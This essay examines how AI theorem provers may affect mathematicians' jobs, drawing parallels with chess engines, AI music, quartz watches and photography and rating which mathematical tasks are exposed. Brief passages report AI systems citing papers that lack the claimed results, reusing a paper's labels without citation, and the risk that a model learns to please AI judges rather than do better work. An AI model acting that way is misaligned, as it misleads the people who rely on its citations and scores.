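All these comparisons treat the AI prover as a kind of recording. A recording repeats an earlier performance, so it needs a composer and players. Sound film therefore ruined the people who played the same music repeatedly and enriched some of those who wrote it. Film studios were soon searching nightclubs for songwriters.

Unlike a recording, a prover can produce original work. Archer gave the AI model Grok a lemma that he had left unproved, with a note of regret, in his 1993 thesis. The response was that the inequality he needed does not hold in general, with an explanation of where his argument broke down. Archer wrote that he had preferred feeling merely sad about the lemma to feeling sad and inadequate. His recordings of Bach are no help with a piece that nobody has played yet, whereas the model dealt with a question that perhaps nobody but Archer had asked.

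AI takes over some of the mathematical equivalent of composing, whereas sound film did not take over composing in music. The mathematicians in the pianist's position would be those who present results that others have found, as mathematicians have always sometimes done in lectures and surveys. Ben Green's short proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, reached with a model's help, is a little like a fine performance of someone else's piece.

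Once a journal has published a proof, every mathematician in the world can use it, and an extra reader costs nothing. Printing spread theorems this way long before the gramophone spread concerts. Universities nevertheless went on employing thousands of mathematicians who were not stars, although by Rosen's reasoning a few stars should have driven out everyone else long ago.

There has been room for many mathematicians partly because universities also pay them to teach, and students in Leeds need a lecturer in Leeds, whoever proved the theorems on the syllabus. The other reason is that even the best number theorist can work on only a few problems at once, which leaves thousands of others to people who are less gifted or interested in something else. Mathematicians could also specialize in small parts of the subject, because a proof about prime numbers is no substitute for a proof about fluids.

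Provers remove much of that protection. No human star could have matched OpenAI's October release, in which one model produced results on hundreds of problems from many fields. Attempting one more problem costs little, and that cost hardly rises with the number of problems. Recording created the same condition for performance. If superstar economics comes to proof search, the stars will be a handful of models, and most of the gains may go to the companies that own them, as Columbia's gains went to Easton.

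This is hardest on mathematicians who prove respectable theorems that the leaders of their field had no time for. They are the mathematicians most like the cinema musicians, who also made a steady living because the best players could not play everywhere at once.

### Who would buy the tickets?

Eldan's pianists depend on the people who "still come to hear them". Many people enjoy a Chopin nocturne without being able to play the piano, but hardly anyone outside a specialism can follow a research proof, and those who can are mostly colleagues with no reason to pay for it. A popular lecture or a video about prime numbers can attract a large audience, but these are superstar goods too, because one good video serves the whole world. The people who make them also need not be research mathematicians.

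Research mathematics has seldom relied on an audience. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes how scientists used to support themselves. Archimedes did military engineering, Fermat was a lawyer, Newton ran the Royal Mint, and Darwin had private means. Governments began to pay for pure research only with the royal academies and research universities, from the seventeenth century onwards. A community of peers who read each other's work, at first in letters, lasted through all these arrangements. This history gives some reason to think that mathematics itself will survive, but it doesn't help a postdoc who needs a salary, since Fermat did his mathematics outside his paid work, much like Hampshire's evenings.

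Modern research money also comes from a small number of funders. A mathematician who commented on an essay by the mathematician David Bessis remarked that almost nobody knows what mathematicians do, that most people probably assume they are paid to teach, and that mathematicians themselves largely decide how to divide the research money governments provide. A profession funded this way will not lose its income overnight because the public prefers a machine, as cinema musicians did. But it does need to keep persuading its funders, who could change their minds without any public outcry.

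The conservatory has the same weakness, but it also has an advantage. People who give money to an opera house can go to the opera. In parts of Europe the state pays most of the cost, and voters tolerate this partly because some of them attend and because a famous company brings prestige to its city. Resident number theorists probably wouldn't give a city anything similar to show visitors.

Mathematicians have a source of income that musicians lack, because students of engineering, economics and biology have to pass mathematics courses whether they like the subject or not. Kisin's comparison with an English department therefore describes how mathematicians are paid better than the comparison with musicians does, since critics also earn their salaries mainly by teaching. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) asks whether society values mathematicians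 for their theorems or for the students they train. If it is for the students, machine proofs threaten salaries less than Hampshire fears. They may still threaten the research time that comes with those salaries, since lecturers who do no research can teach calculus well.

### Songs by the thousand

AI-generated music is a closer parallel than recording, because a music generator produces new songs on request as a prover produces new proofs. It also shows what can happen when new work costs almost nothing to make. The streaming service Deezer reported in October, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, which include plays by programs as well as people.

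Even that figure overstates the audience for AI music, which has so far taken over uploads but not listening. In 2025 up to 85 per cent of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, mostly from programs that play a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If the proportion were the same in 2026, genuine listening to AI music would be between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams.

This does not prove that people prefer human music. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, where many listeners find new songs, so its policy must explain part of the gap. Most human uploads also get very few plays. And listeners often choose a song because they like the singer, want to see her on tour or want to share her music with friends, which gives a known human performer an advantage that has little to do with the sound.

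Mathematics had a similar glut after the October release. Readers are scarce there too, and they went straight to a few famous problems. Most of the other papers will probably get few careful readers, as most papers by people do. But a theorem does not need many readers to be useful. A track that nobody plays is worthless, while a correct lemma can go unread for years until somebody needs it, and an AI model can now find it.

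The musicians' best defence is that a fan may refuse to listen to a song on learning that a machine made it. That defence is also weaker in mathematics. An engineer who needs an inequality wants to know whether it is true, and Lean can often check that regardless of who wrote the proof. Mathematicians do care who found a proof, as Hampshire's essay shows, and their journals could favour human authors as Deezer favours human singers. That would protect credit within the profession, but it wouldn't stop engineers from using inequalities proved by machines.

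The effect on training worries musicians as well. The Financial Times' *Classical music has survived for centuries. Will AI kill it?* describes Dinkins, who composed a piece with ChatGPT and advice from the singer who will perform it. She loved being able to do it but felt that she shouldn't be able to. The article also raises the question of why anyone would teach a skill that a machine can supply. Archer has a good answer for the piano: people like playing it, and amateurs' lessons provide a living for many professional musicians. Mathematics has far fewer adult amateurs who pay for lessons, so its teachers depend on universities continuing to think that students should learn to prove things for themselves. The mathematician Andrew Granville gave a reason for students to do so when he told Quanta Magazine that his own understanding came from "getting your hands dirty" rather than from the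 bigger picture.

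## Why do some skills still earn a living after machines surpass them?

Most cinema pianists lost their jobs to recorded sound. Chess grandmasters have kept theirs, although a free phone program plays better than any of them. Swiss watchmakers lost most of their trade to more accurate quartz watches in the 1970s but later won much of it back. Painters of small, cheap portraits never recovered from photography. In each case, the outcome depended on who was paying and what they wanted.

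### Chess after Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, and commentators began to discuss the death of chess. Within about ten years no human could compete with a good chess program, or *engine*. Yet chess is more popular than ever, as Leykekhman reports in *Lessons from Chess* (2026), and millions of people play online every day. Chess had longer to adjust than mathematics has had. Mikhail Botvinnik, a world champion who also worked on chess programs, expected them to play like masters by 1975, but that took more than a decade longer.

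In *On chess and mathematics*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2026) attributes the survival of chess to what its fans enjoy. They like to watch Hikaru Nakamura's face when Magnus Carlsen unexpectedly gives up a pawn, and hardly any care which engine beats which. Amateurs have even less reason to let a machine play for them, since they play for the sake of playing.

Sponsors and fans therefore still pay for contests between people, but the money supports very few players. Haggstrom says the usual estimate is that fewer than a hundred earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reports that 26 players won more than $100,000 in 2025 and that only Carlsen won more than $1 million, which fits that estimate. Past success doesn't guarantee high winnings later. Shakhriyar Mamedyarov and Teimour Radjabov of Azerbaijan have each won over $1 million in their careers,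 but Idman.Biz's *Chess.com ranks top prize money earners in chess history* (2026) gives their 2025 winnings as $38,639 and $6,275, counting only tournaments with a prize fund above $10,000. At the 2017 European rapid championship, more than 75 grandmasters competed for a first prize of €4,000, and Dot Esports calculates that taking part left them about €500 out of pocket.

Haggstrom estimates that several thousand more get by on a mixture of prizes, coaching and writing. In The Chess Drum's *Can you make a living playing chess?* (2019), the American grandmaster and commentator Maurice Ashley says that teaching is the steadiest source of income and that nobody can live on playing alone. Streaming pays a few people very well. Nakamura won $588,911 in prizes in 2025 and also has 3.7 million followers online.

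Chess coaching survived even though engines give better advice for free. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the spread of early chess computers, which reached different players at different times. The computers improved people's play by standing in for human training partners, who were scarce. But players who trained this way didn't meet typical human mistakes, so they didn't learn to exploit them. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, argues that engines increased understanding of the game but reduced its creativity and mystery. Haggstrom regrets that opponents now check the engine after a game instead of talking it over.

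### Why teams with a human in them stopped winning

Kasparov hoped that people and engines would play best together. In 1998, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. Such human–computer teams were later called *centaurs*. In 2005 a team with no titled players won an online tournament ahead of grandmasters with computers and the powerful Hydra machines (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*). The winners seem to have succeeded through their skill in using engines. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, found that success in human–engine chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to the person's own playing ability. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the person's usual task was to decide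 which engine to trust when two disagreed.

An example with invented numbers suggests why this stopped working. Suppose a player objects to 90 per cent of an engine's bad moves and 10 per cent of its good ones. If one engine move in five is bad, 69 per cent of the objections are right, and the team gains by acting on them. If only one move in a hundred is bad, about 8 per cent of the objections are right, and acting on them makes the team worse, even though the player's judgement is as good as before.

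In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a written conversation with Koberda about the future of mathematics departments, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich recalls that chess teams of a human and an engine came to lose when the human departed from the engine's preferred move. In a 2017 tournament open to both engines and such teams, an engine playing alone came first and the best team came third. A program now also chooses between engines.

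Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, fared much worse than chess at the board. Nobody can check what a player does at home, so the rules allow engines. Seventeen people entered the 2022 world championship. Aleksander Dronov died with ten games unfinished, and the organisers awarded those games to his opponents. The other 126 games were all drawn, so the ten opponents tied for first place. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning another world final with two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Fans can still watch Carlsen partly because organisers of tournaments at the board can keep engines out by taking away players' phones.

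### Watches as luxuries

Until about 1970, good watches ran on a spring and gears, and the Swiss made most of the best ones. A quartz watch runs on a battery and keeps time by the vibrations of a quartz crystal. The Japanese company Seiko began selling quartz wristwatches at the end of 1969, and within a decade they were cheaper and far more accurate than mechanical ones. Employment in the Swiss watch industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to about 30,000 in the late 1980s.

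Mechanical watches came back as luxuries. Blancpain, an old brand under new owners, advertised that it had never made a quartz watch and never would. The management scholar Ryan Raffaelli attributes the revival largely to a change in what the watches meant to people. Buyers had once wanted them for accurate time, which quartz provided for less, but now wanted them for craftsmanship and prestige, so quartz was no longer a competitor. The Swiss watch industry employs about 65,000 people today. Mechanical watches make up well under half of the watches Switzerland exports but bring in more than four fifths of the export revenue.

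Many of those 65,000 people run computer-controlled machines or work in design and sales rather than at a craftsman's bench. Cheap quartz watches such as the Swatch, launched in 1983, helped to keep the industry going. Its recovery took decades, too long for most of the people who had lost their jobs in the 1970s. Rich buyers pay partly for a belief about how somebody made the watch. The law supports that belief to some extent, because a maker may print "Swiss made" on the dial only if enough of the work took place in Switzerland.

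### Painters after photography

Before 1839 anyone who wanted a lasting picture of a relative's face needed an artist, and many went to miniature painters, whose portraits were small enough to wear in a locket. Photographers could then offer a more exact likeness for much less money. The German critic Walter Benjamin wrote in 1931 that the portrait miniature was photography's real victim, and that by 1840 most miniature painters had already become photographers. The date is surely too early, since Louis Daguerre's process had been public for barely a year, but many did switch. Others found work colouring photographs by hand. Like the human computers who learned to program, they kept an income by moving to work that the new machine created.

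Painters of large oil portraits lost less. John Singer Sargent earned a great deal from rich sitters sixty years after Daguerre introduced his photographic process, and universities still commission paintings of their retiring heads. Such customers could choose a photograph, but they want a painted object and some ceremony. American statistics count portrait painters together with sculptors and illustrators, so their number is unclear, but there must be far fewer of them than photographers.

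Some painters changed the purpose of painting. The Impressionists tried to capture passing light, and later artists gave up likeness altogether. Photography probably encouraged this change, though paint in tubes and a new kind of art dealer also mattered. Collectors and museums now pay for one artist's way of seeing and for owning the original. That market has made a few painters rich, but it did not help the miniature painters, whose customers had wanted portraits to remember people by.

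### Mathematics as a game

In all of these trades, people kept earning a living where customers wanted something because a person had done it, and where those customers had some assurance that a person had. How many could do so depended on how many such customers there were and how much each would spend.

Mathematics can meet these conditions as a game. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) cites chess as a precedent for people and machines coexisting, because players train with engines, use them to revisit old theories and invent competitions that allow different amounts of help. Dahlgren, in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* (2026), writes that AI has brought mathematics public attention, much as Deep Blue did for chess. The blogger bwangpj thinks that mathematical olympiads should continue like chess tournaments, however far machines surpass people.

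Olympiads can enforce a ban on AI because invigilators can watch contestants for a few hours. A research project is more like correspondence chess, since it lasts months or years and happens largely in private. A journal for unaided proofs would have to take its authors' word that they hadn't used AI. Windows on Theory similarly accepts that recreational and competitive mathematics may set their own standards, but doubts that mathematics without AI can survive as an academic field.

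The game would also have to pay its players. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who compared receiving a machine's proof to being dropped by air on the summit of Everest. Climbers value the climb, but most pay for it themselves, and the people who earn a regular living on the mountain are their guides. Chess is similar, with coaches in place of guides. Olympiad contestants are school pupils who receive medals, so the paid work is in training them.

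### Mathematics as a luxury

A luxury trade in theorems looks less likely than one in watches or paintings, because a buyer cannot own a theorem as he can own a watch. Anyone who reads a theorem can use it, and every copy is as good as the first. Donors can support mathematicians instead, as they do when they endow professorships, but few do.

Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, approaches the question through Benjamin's best-known essay, which argues that a painting has an *aura*, roughly the authority and distance it has because it is a single object with its own history. Photographs and other copies weaken the aura, because people see the picture everywhere and no longer have to stand before the original. Mathematics may have something like an aura too, even though a proof is valid whoever found it. Enayat, a logician in Gothenburg, points out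 that mathematicians keep naming concepts and results after people, as in Hilbert space or Noether's theorem. They also describe problems as resisting them, which resembles Benjamin's remark that an object with an aura seems to return our gaze. A theorem from an AI system can have a valid proof but no recognisable person behind it.

Enayat also draws a more hopeful idea from Benjamin, that AI may let mathematicians notice structures they would have missed. Enlargement and slow motion did something similar for photographers, revealing details no eye had seen, which Benjamin called the "optical unconscious". The essay is speculative and is more about how mathematics feels to those who do it than about how they earn a living. It is gloomy about livelihoods, because Enayat suspects that commercial interests will take over pure mathematics and put profitable truths ahead of beautiful ones. Aura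 may well keep Noether's theorem famous, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay mathematicians to prove new theorems.

### A theorem is more than a game

The algebraist Srivastava (2026) argues in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* that mathematics will not become a high-level hobby. The value of a chess game lies in the playing because the game has no content beyond itself, whereas people can use a theorem in mathematics, physics or engineering. To use it, they must know what its assumptions mean and when they hold, so Srivastava concludes that the more theorems machines prove, the more people will have to interpret them.

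Haggstrom starts from the same difference but reaches the opposite conclusion. He is a national master at chess, and in the late 1990s a teammate urged him to train harder. He declined because mathematics, which he enjoyed about as much, also gave him a salary. He argues that society pays for mathematics because engineers and scientists need it, and he thinks the money for pure mathematics would shrink to almost nothing without those uses. People who cross a bridge want it to stand and don't care whether a person proved the mathematics behind it, so a machine's theorem can replace a mathematician's even though an engine's games can't replace Carlsen's.

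Haggstrom has the stronger argument about pay. Theorems are more important than chess games because they are useful, and for the same reason it doesn't matter to most of their users whether a person or a machine proved them. Srivastava could still be right if engineers keep needing a person to explain what a theorem assumes, but that depends on models remaining worse than people at explaining.

Another difference between chess and mathematics favours the mathematicians. Leykekhman quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who observed that one lapse can lose a game of chess, while one success among many failed attempts can make a mathematician's name. A person who helps an AI prover can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be useful. An 8 per cent chance of being right ruined the centaur in the example above, but a mathematician whose suggestions led to solutions for 8 per cent of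 the problems a prover had failed to solve would be very valuable.

Such suggestions might be new concepts. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, the rest cannot be covered with dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. Failed attempts don't prove this, but the colours do, because each domino covers one light and one dark square, while the missing corners have the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, uses this puzzle to argue that a chess player can manage any position with ideas learned beforehand, while a mathematical problem may demand an idea that nobody has had yet. He thought AI systems could not create such an idea while working on a problem. The new auxiliary equation behind OpenAI's local smoothing proof has since made that limit look doubtful.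 Human–machine teams may still last longer in mathematics than in chess, provided that people's ideas sometimes work where the model's fail and cost less than running the model again. But computing for a typical October result costs perhaps a few hundred dollars, which would pay for little of a professor's time.

Teaching is the steadiest income in chess, and mathematicians could also rely on it. Koberda and Kontorovich suppose that AI can solve any problem without human help and explain mathematics better than any person. Kontorovich maintains that most people would still choose to learn from other people, citing pupils' dislike of lessons on a screen during the pandemic and the failure of massive online courses. Koberda is less sure, because a future system might be better company than most of the people a student knows. The survival of chess coaches gives Kontorovich's view limited support,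 because for most of the past thirty years engines gave pupils only a move and a numerical evaluation, and a person had to explain why the move was good. Language models can also explain moves, so the coaches' experience is weak evidence of how mathematics teachers will fare against them.

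## Which parts of mathematical work are most exposed?

A mathematician's job includes many separate tasks. By the end of 2026, machines did some of them better than almost anyone and had hardly begun on others.

Exposure is also a matter of degree. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao writes the claim that AI can do mathematics as a template, with blanks for the AI tools, the research tasks, the expense, the amount of human supervision, the success rate and the quality. People who argue about AI often fill in these blanks differently. In OpenAI's October release, the model had little supervision but fully solved only about 234 of roughly 4,000 problems, or 6 per cent. No mathematician could match that output, but the success rate is still poor for a doctoral student who needs one particular problem solved.

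### Why proofs came first

Tanya Klowden and Tao argue in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that a computer can check a deductive proof, but not the reasons for pursuing a question, the rough arguments that make a result plausible, or the trial and error that led to it. Those parts therefore suit *reinforcement learning* less well. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. The score has to be quick to compute and hard to fool, because the model may need millions of attempts. Lean provides such a score for proofs. Nothing comparable exists for a new concept, whose value depends on what other people later do with it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, discussed in 2026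 how it can take a century to check a conceptual breakthrough.

Klowden and Tao add that there is little material to learn from, because journals publish the proof that worked and leave out most of the failures and hunches that came before it. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) suggests that, in research generally, easy checking helps to explain the fast progress in fields where a computer can run a candidate program or repeat a numerical result. It adds that open-ended theory still needs a great deal of expert evaluation.

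Money may affect which tasks are exposed as much as ease of checking does. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) reports that technology companies have spent billions of dollars on getting language models to prove theorems, and orders of magnitude less on other uses of AI, such as detecting patterns in mathematical data or searching for interesting objects. If proofs came first mainly because they can be checked, other tasks should stay protected until someone finds a way to score them. But if the main reason is money, the gap could close as soon as companies fund other uses. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a famous theorem with a proof checked in Lean impresses investors in a way that a good definition can't.

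The criterion also has a limit, because models learn from imitation and people's ratings as well as from automatic scores. That is how they learned to write fluent prose, although no program can check whether prose is good. Machines are therefore likely to take over hard-to-check tasks later, and perhaps less completely, but they may still do so.

The table applies the criterion to thirteen tasks. The exposure ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence discussed below.

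| Task | How to tell whether it went well | Exposure in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Run it again | Almost complete | Decide what to calculate |
| Counterexample search | Usually a direct calculation | High | Say what would count as one |
| Literature search | Open the papers it lists | High | Confirm that they contain the result |
| Extending known results | Check the proof, then ask whether it is new | High | Judge whether the extension is worth having |
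| Proof search on stated problems | Lean or referees | High | State the problem, explain the answer |
| Formalising | Lean, then a reader for the statement | High | Compare the statement with the original, tidy the library |
| Checking | A second check by other means | Partial | Read whatever Lean doesn't cover |
| Exposition | Readers understand it | Partial | Find the main idea and bring it out |
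| Choosing problems | Other people take up the answer, often years later | Partial | Most of the judging |
| Making definitions | Other people adopt them, often years later | Low so far | Nearly all of it |
| Building theories | The theory solves problems nobody had in mind | Low so far | Nearly all of it |
| Supervising | The student becomes independent | Low, but the old method is failing | Choose the work, judge the student |
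| Teaching | Students can do it unaided | Partial | Motivate, examine, explain in person |

### Calculating, reading and proving

Calculation has been almost fully exposed for decades. Models now also write and run programs, so a mathematician can ask for a test in ordinary words. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026), who studies the mathematics of black holes, describes using AI to check calculations, explain papers, and try out examples and counterexamples. He questions the answers constantly, because a plausible one may contain an error or fail to address the central difficulty.

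Mathematicians most commonly use AI for reading. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than twenty of them at the International Congress in July. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a doctoral student at Brandeis University, said that he used to have to read a 500-page textbook to borrow a tool from another field, without knowing whether it would help. He now uses a model to find the pages he needs.

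Models can also mislead their users about the literature. Some AI solutions to the First Proof problems cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. Klowden and Tao describe a subtler problem with a website of open problems, where Tao had helped to organise an effort to record what AI tools found in the literature about each one. The tools then began to rely on those records as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything the first search had missed.

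Machines are strong at finding examples and counterexamples, as the Jacobian conjecture showed. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez told Understanding AI that ChatGPT had constructed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule) with special properties he needed. He thought it would have been very hard to find even with a computer program. But he knew which properties to ask for, and the example was one part of a larger project.

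Extending known results is the task that should worry most mathematicians, because it is what most of them do. Eduardo Sontag argues this in an essay also called *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. A researcher typically studies some papers, finds a gap that looks manageable, proves something a little beyond what is known, and publishes it. Sontag lists four typical tasks: proving a known theorem under slightly weaker assumptions, verifying technical lemmas, exploring how a model behaves as its parameters change, and testing conjectures numerically or looking for counterexamples. All four are local and well structured, with established methods. He expects AI systems to produce such results continuously, which he calls "theorem mining", while mathematicians choose the direction and judge what matters, like the conductor of an orchestra.

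*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) shows how little of this work a person may now need to do. It studies how efficiently one way of copying symbols can imitate another, and it gives an unusually precise account of who did what. A researcher named Kosoy had asked the question. The author started, stopped and redirected the AI systems, which found the results. OpenAI's Codex first showed that the loss grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1/6 and no faster than about *n* to the power 1/4. Anthropic's Claude then raised the lower exponent almost to 1/4 and later found simpler proofs. Claude also drafted the text, which the author edited.

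The best measurements of proof search on stated problems come from First Proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a June test of four AI systems on ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research. Each question had a proof of at most eight pages that nobody had published. The researchers ran the systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no further help. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system produced each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

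The systems did best when a problem resembled published work, as one would expect from Sontag's argument. Three of them solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the proof of an earlier problem from a paper by the same author. Several solutions reused that paper's terminology and labels without citing it, which would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission. But on a problem about random processes, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

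A third batch followed in October, also with a 24-hour limit. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Three other systems solved four, three and none. In June, four systems together had solved seven, though the October problems were new, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

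### Checking, formalising and explaining

When machines find proofs quickly, somebody has to check them. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes AI-guided work on Banach spaces, a central subject in analysis, and names verification rather than proof generation as one of the project's main bottlenecks. The June batch of First Proof gives an idea of how long checking takes. If its thirty referees worked only on the solutions during their two-day meeting, they spent about a day and a half of expert time on each. At that rate, checking the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release would take about 1,100 days of expert time, or five working years. The true figure is probably higher, since the First Proof solutions were at most twelve pages long.

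Models can do some of the checking. In the work on copying symbols, Claude and Codex reviewed each other's results with the source hidden, and an independent audit followed with a probability of one in ten. Two different models should have fewer errors in common than one model checking itself, but they may still share some because they have learned from much of the same literature.

Formalising a proof removes most of the doubt about its correctness, and the effort required has fallen quickly. In March, Klowden and Tao estimated that it took five to ten times as much effort as writing the ordinary proof. In September, GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Tests with known answers have become so easy for models that *Formal Conjectures* (2026) uses unsolved research problems.

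The remaining task is to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that if *n* is greater than 2, no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Mathematicians who state it this way implicitly exclude zero, but Lean's natural numbers include it. Since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, a careless translation would let a model "disprove" the theorem with a valid formal proof. Klainerman adds that the prose proof of a result and its Lean version can differ, so Lean's check covers only the Lean version. He cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that identified such discrepancies for Navier–Stokes.

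A correct formal proof may also be of little use to anyone else. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes how, early in 2026, the start-up Math Inc produced a Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing equal balls in 8 and 24 dimensions. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and had no clear structure that others could build on. The volunteers who maintain Lean's standard library, some of whom had been formalising the same work for years, were furious. Alex Kontorovich uses the term *canonisation* for the missing step of rewriting a one-off formal proof as general, reusable material that fits the library. This step can change the definitions and sometimes the theorem itself.

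Tao used the same word more broadly in his lecture at the International Congress, for the process by which a result becomes part of the accepted theory that the next generation learns. Freiberger and Thomas (2026) report in *ICM 2026* that he considered it the most valuable stage of mathematical work and the one least open to optimisation by AI.

Explaining proofs is only partly exposed. First Proof's referees often complained that AI solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes citing only "standard arguments". Models have since helped people find much shorter proofs, as they did for Landau–Siegel zeros. In Klainerman's field, the proof that black holes are stable runs to well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter one that reveals the essential mechanisms. That would require new concepts as well as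 better writing.

### Choosing problems

Machines can generate conjectures in large numbers. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) presents 78 conjectures about the distribution of prime numbers and cites an earlier system that generated over 12,000 candidates, of which about 3,700 were valid and nontrivial. Bryan Birch, whose conjecture with Swinnerton-Dyer began with computer calculations, has proposed a much harder test for machine discoveries. Among other things, a discovery must be important enough to start new research, and it can take years to find out whether it is.

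Researchers have only recently begun to build systems that try to pick good problems. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) observes that earlier systems mostly searched for mathematical objects, and makes "taste" in problems an explicit goal. In a November experiment, described in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 one research paper at a time, with a budget of $7 and an hour, and asked for a single new conjecture that an expert would think worth working on. Some agents worked however they liked, while the others had to draw up a graph of related theorems, recording how each one changed the setting, assumptions or conclusion of an earlier one.

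One of the thirty papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game with two piles of tokens. Players take turns removing any number from one pile, or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. A player who faces piles of 1 and 2, 3 and 5, or 4 and 7 will lose to a perfect opponent, and a formula involving the golden ratio generates all such positions. The paper proved that if one arbitrarily switches finitely many positions between winning and losing, the old pattern eventually reappears, shifted by a whole number.

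Both agents investigated whether the same holds for a family of related games and found by computation that whole-number shifts did not work. The agent without a graph treated this as the limit of the result and proposed a refinement for the original game instead. The agent with a graph followed citations to a 2009 paper in which the shift was a fraction, then proposed a conjecture that covers both papers' theorems and every game in the family.

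Three AI judges from different companies compared the conjectures from all thirty papers and preferred the graph method in 50 comparisons and the free method in 29, with 11 ties. A mathematician who had written twelve of the papers compared the conjectures for those twelve without knowing which method produced which, and preferred the graph method for eight. Random choices would favor the graph method for eight or more of the twelve papers about one time in five, so the case for it is not strong. But the Wythoff agent's reasoning looks much like a capable doctoral student's, including the decision to follow up a failure.

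The method also has limits. The graph leads agents to extend known theorems, as Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge, and may miss surprising connections between distant subjects. Nobody has yet proved any of the conjectures. Training models to do better would require a way to score conjectures, and the obvious scores are flawed. Rewarding conjectures that a model can prove favours routine ones, while rewarding ambition favours implausible ones. AI judges could provide a score that balances provability and ambition. In this experiment, the judges' majority verdict matched the mathematician's on nine of twelve papers, which is promising, but the mismatches were frequent enough that a model could learn to please the judges rather than make better conjectures.

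Klainerman's view of Navier–Stokes shows the kind of judgement involved. The prize allowed solutions with an external force, and the AI used a specially designed force. He thinks the resulting flow is probably too unstable to teach much about real fluids. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth from all starting conditions outside some exceptional set, a question that carries no prize. A model given a list of famous problems would not have produced that objection, though it might have if asked to criticise the list.

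### Definitions and theories

Bessis's own career is his best evidence that the most valuable work isn't proving theorems. He considers one of his strongest results, about structures called Garside categories, shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never published the paper in a journal, but others built on its definitions and included them in a 700-page book. Bessis made his reputation by using one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture about groups generated by certain reflections. He now says that when he proved that theorem he was "a social parasite" of the better mathematician he had been when he wrote the definitions.

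In his account, mathematicians were rewarded for theorems because theorems are easy to judge and used to be impossible to prove without new ideas. A solved conjecture was such reliable evidence of a useful new concept that hiring committees could count only the theorems. AI breaks this connection because a model can solve a conjecture without producing a concept that anyone else can use. People who build concepts would then do the valuable work but have nothing to show a hiring committee.

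Klainerman supports the claim about value by comparing two results from the 1820s and 1830s. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Galois's theory transformed algebra and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but a committee that rewarded the first proof would have chosen Abel.

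But definitions may be less safe from machines than Bessis suggests. He believes that the literature contains an enormous number of unnoticed connections, which he calls the Overhang, and that models will be very good at finding them because they can absorb far more than the few hundred papers a mathematician reads in a career. His own best idea was the definition that settled his conjecture, and soon after inventing it he found that it was essentially equivalent to a construction from a distant part of algebra. He admits that a good language model might have noticed the resemblance early and reached the result before he did.

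The computer scientist Boaz Barak also sees problem solving as partly a test. In an August essay on Windows on Theory, he argues that mathematicians prized open problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to verify that a person has done something new and interesting. AI companies chose them for the same reason, as the quickest way to convince sceptics. Machines' early fame for solving problems is therefore poor evidence that they can do nothing else. Barak warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories will be disappointed.

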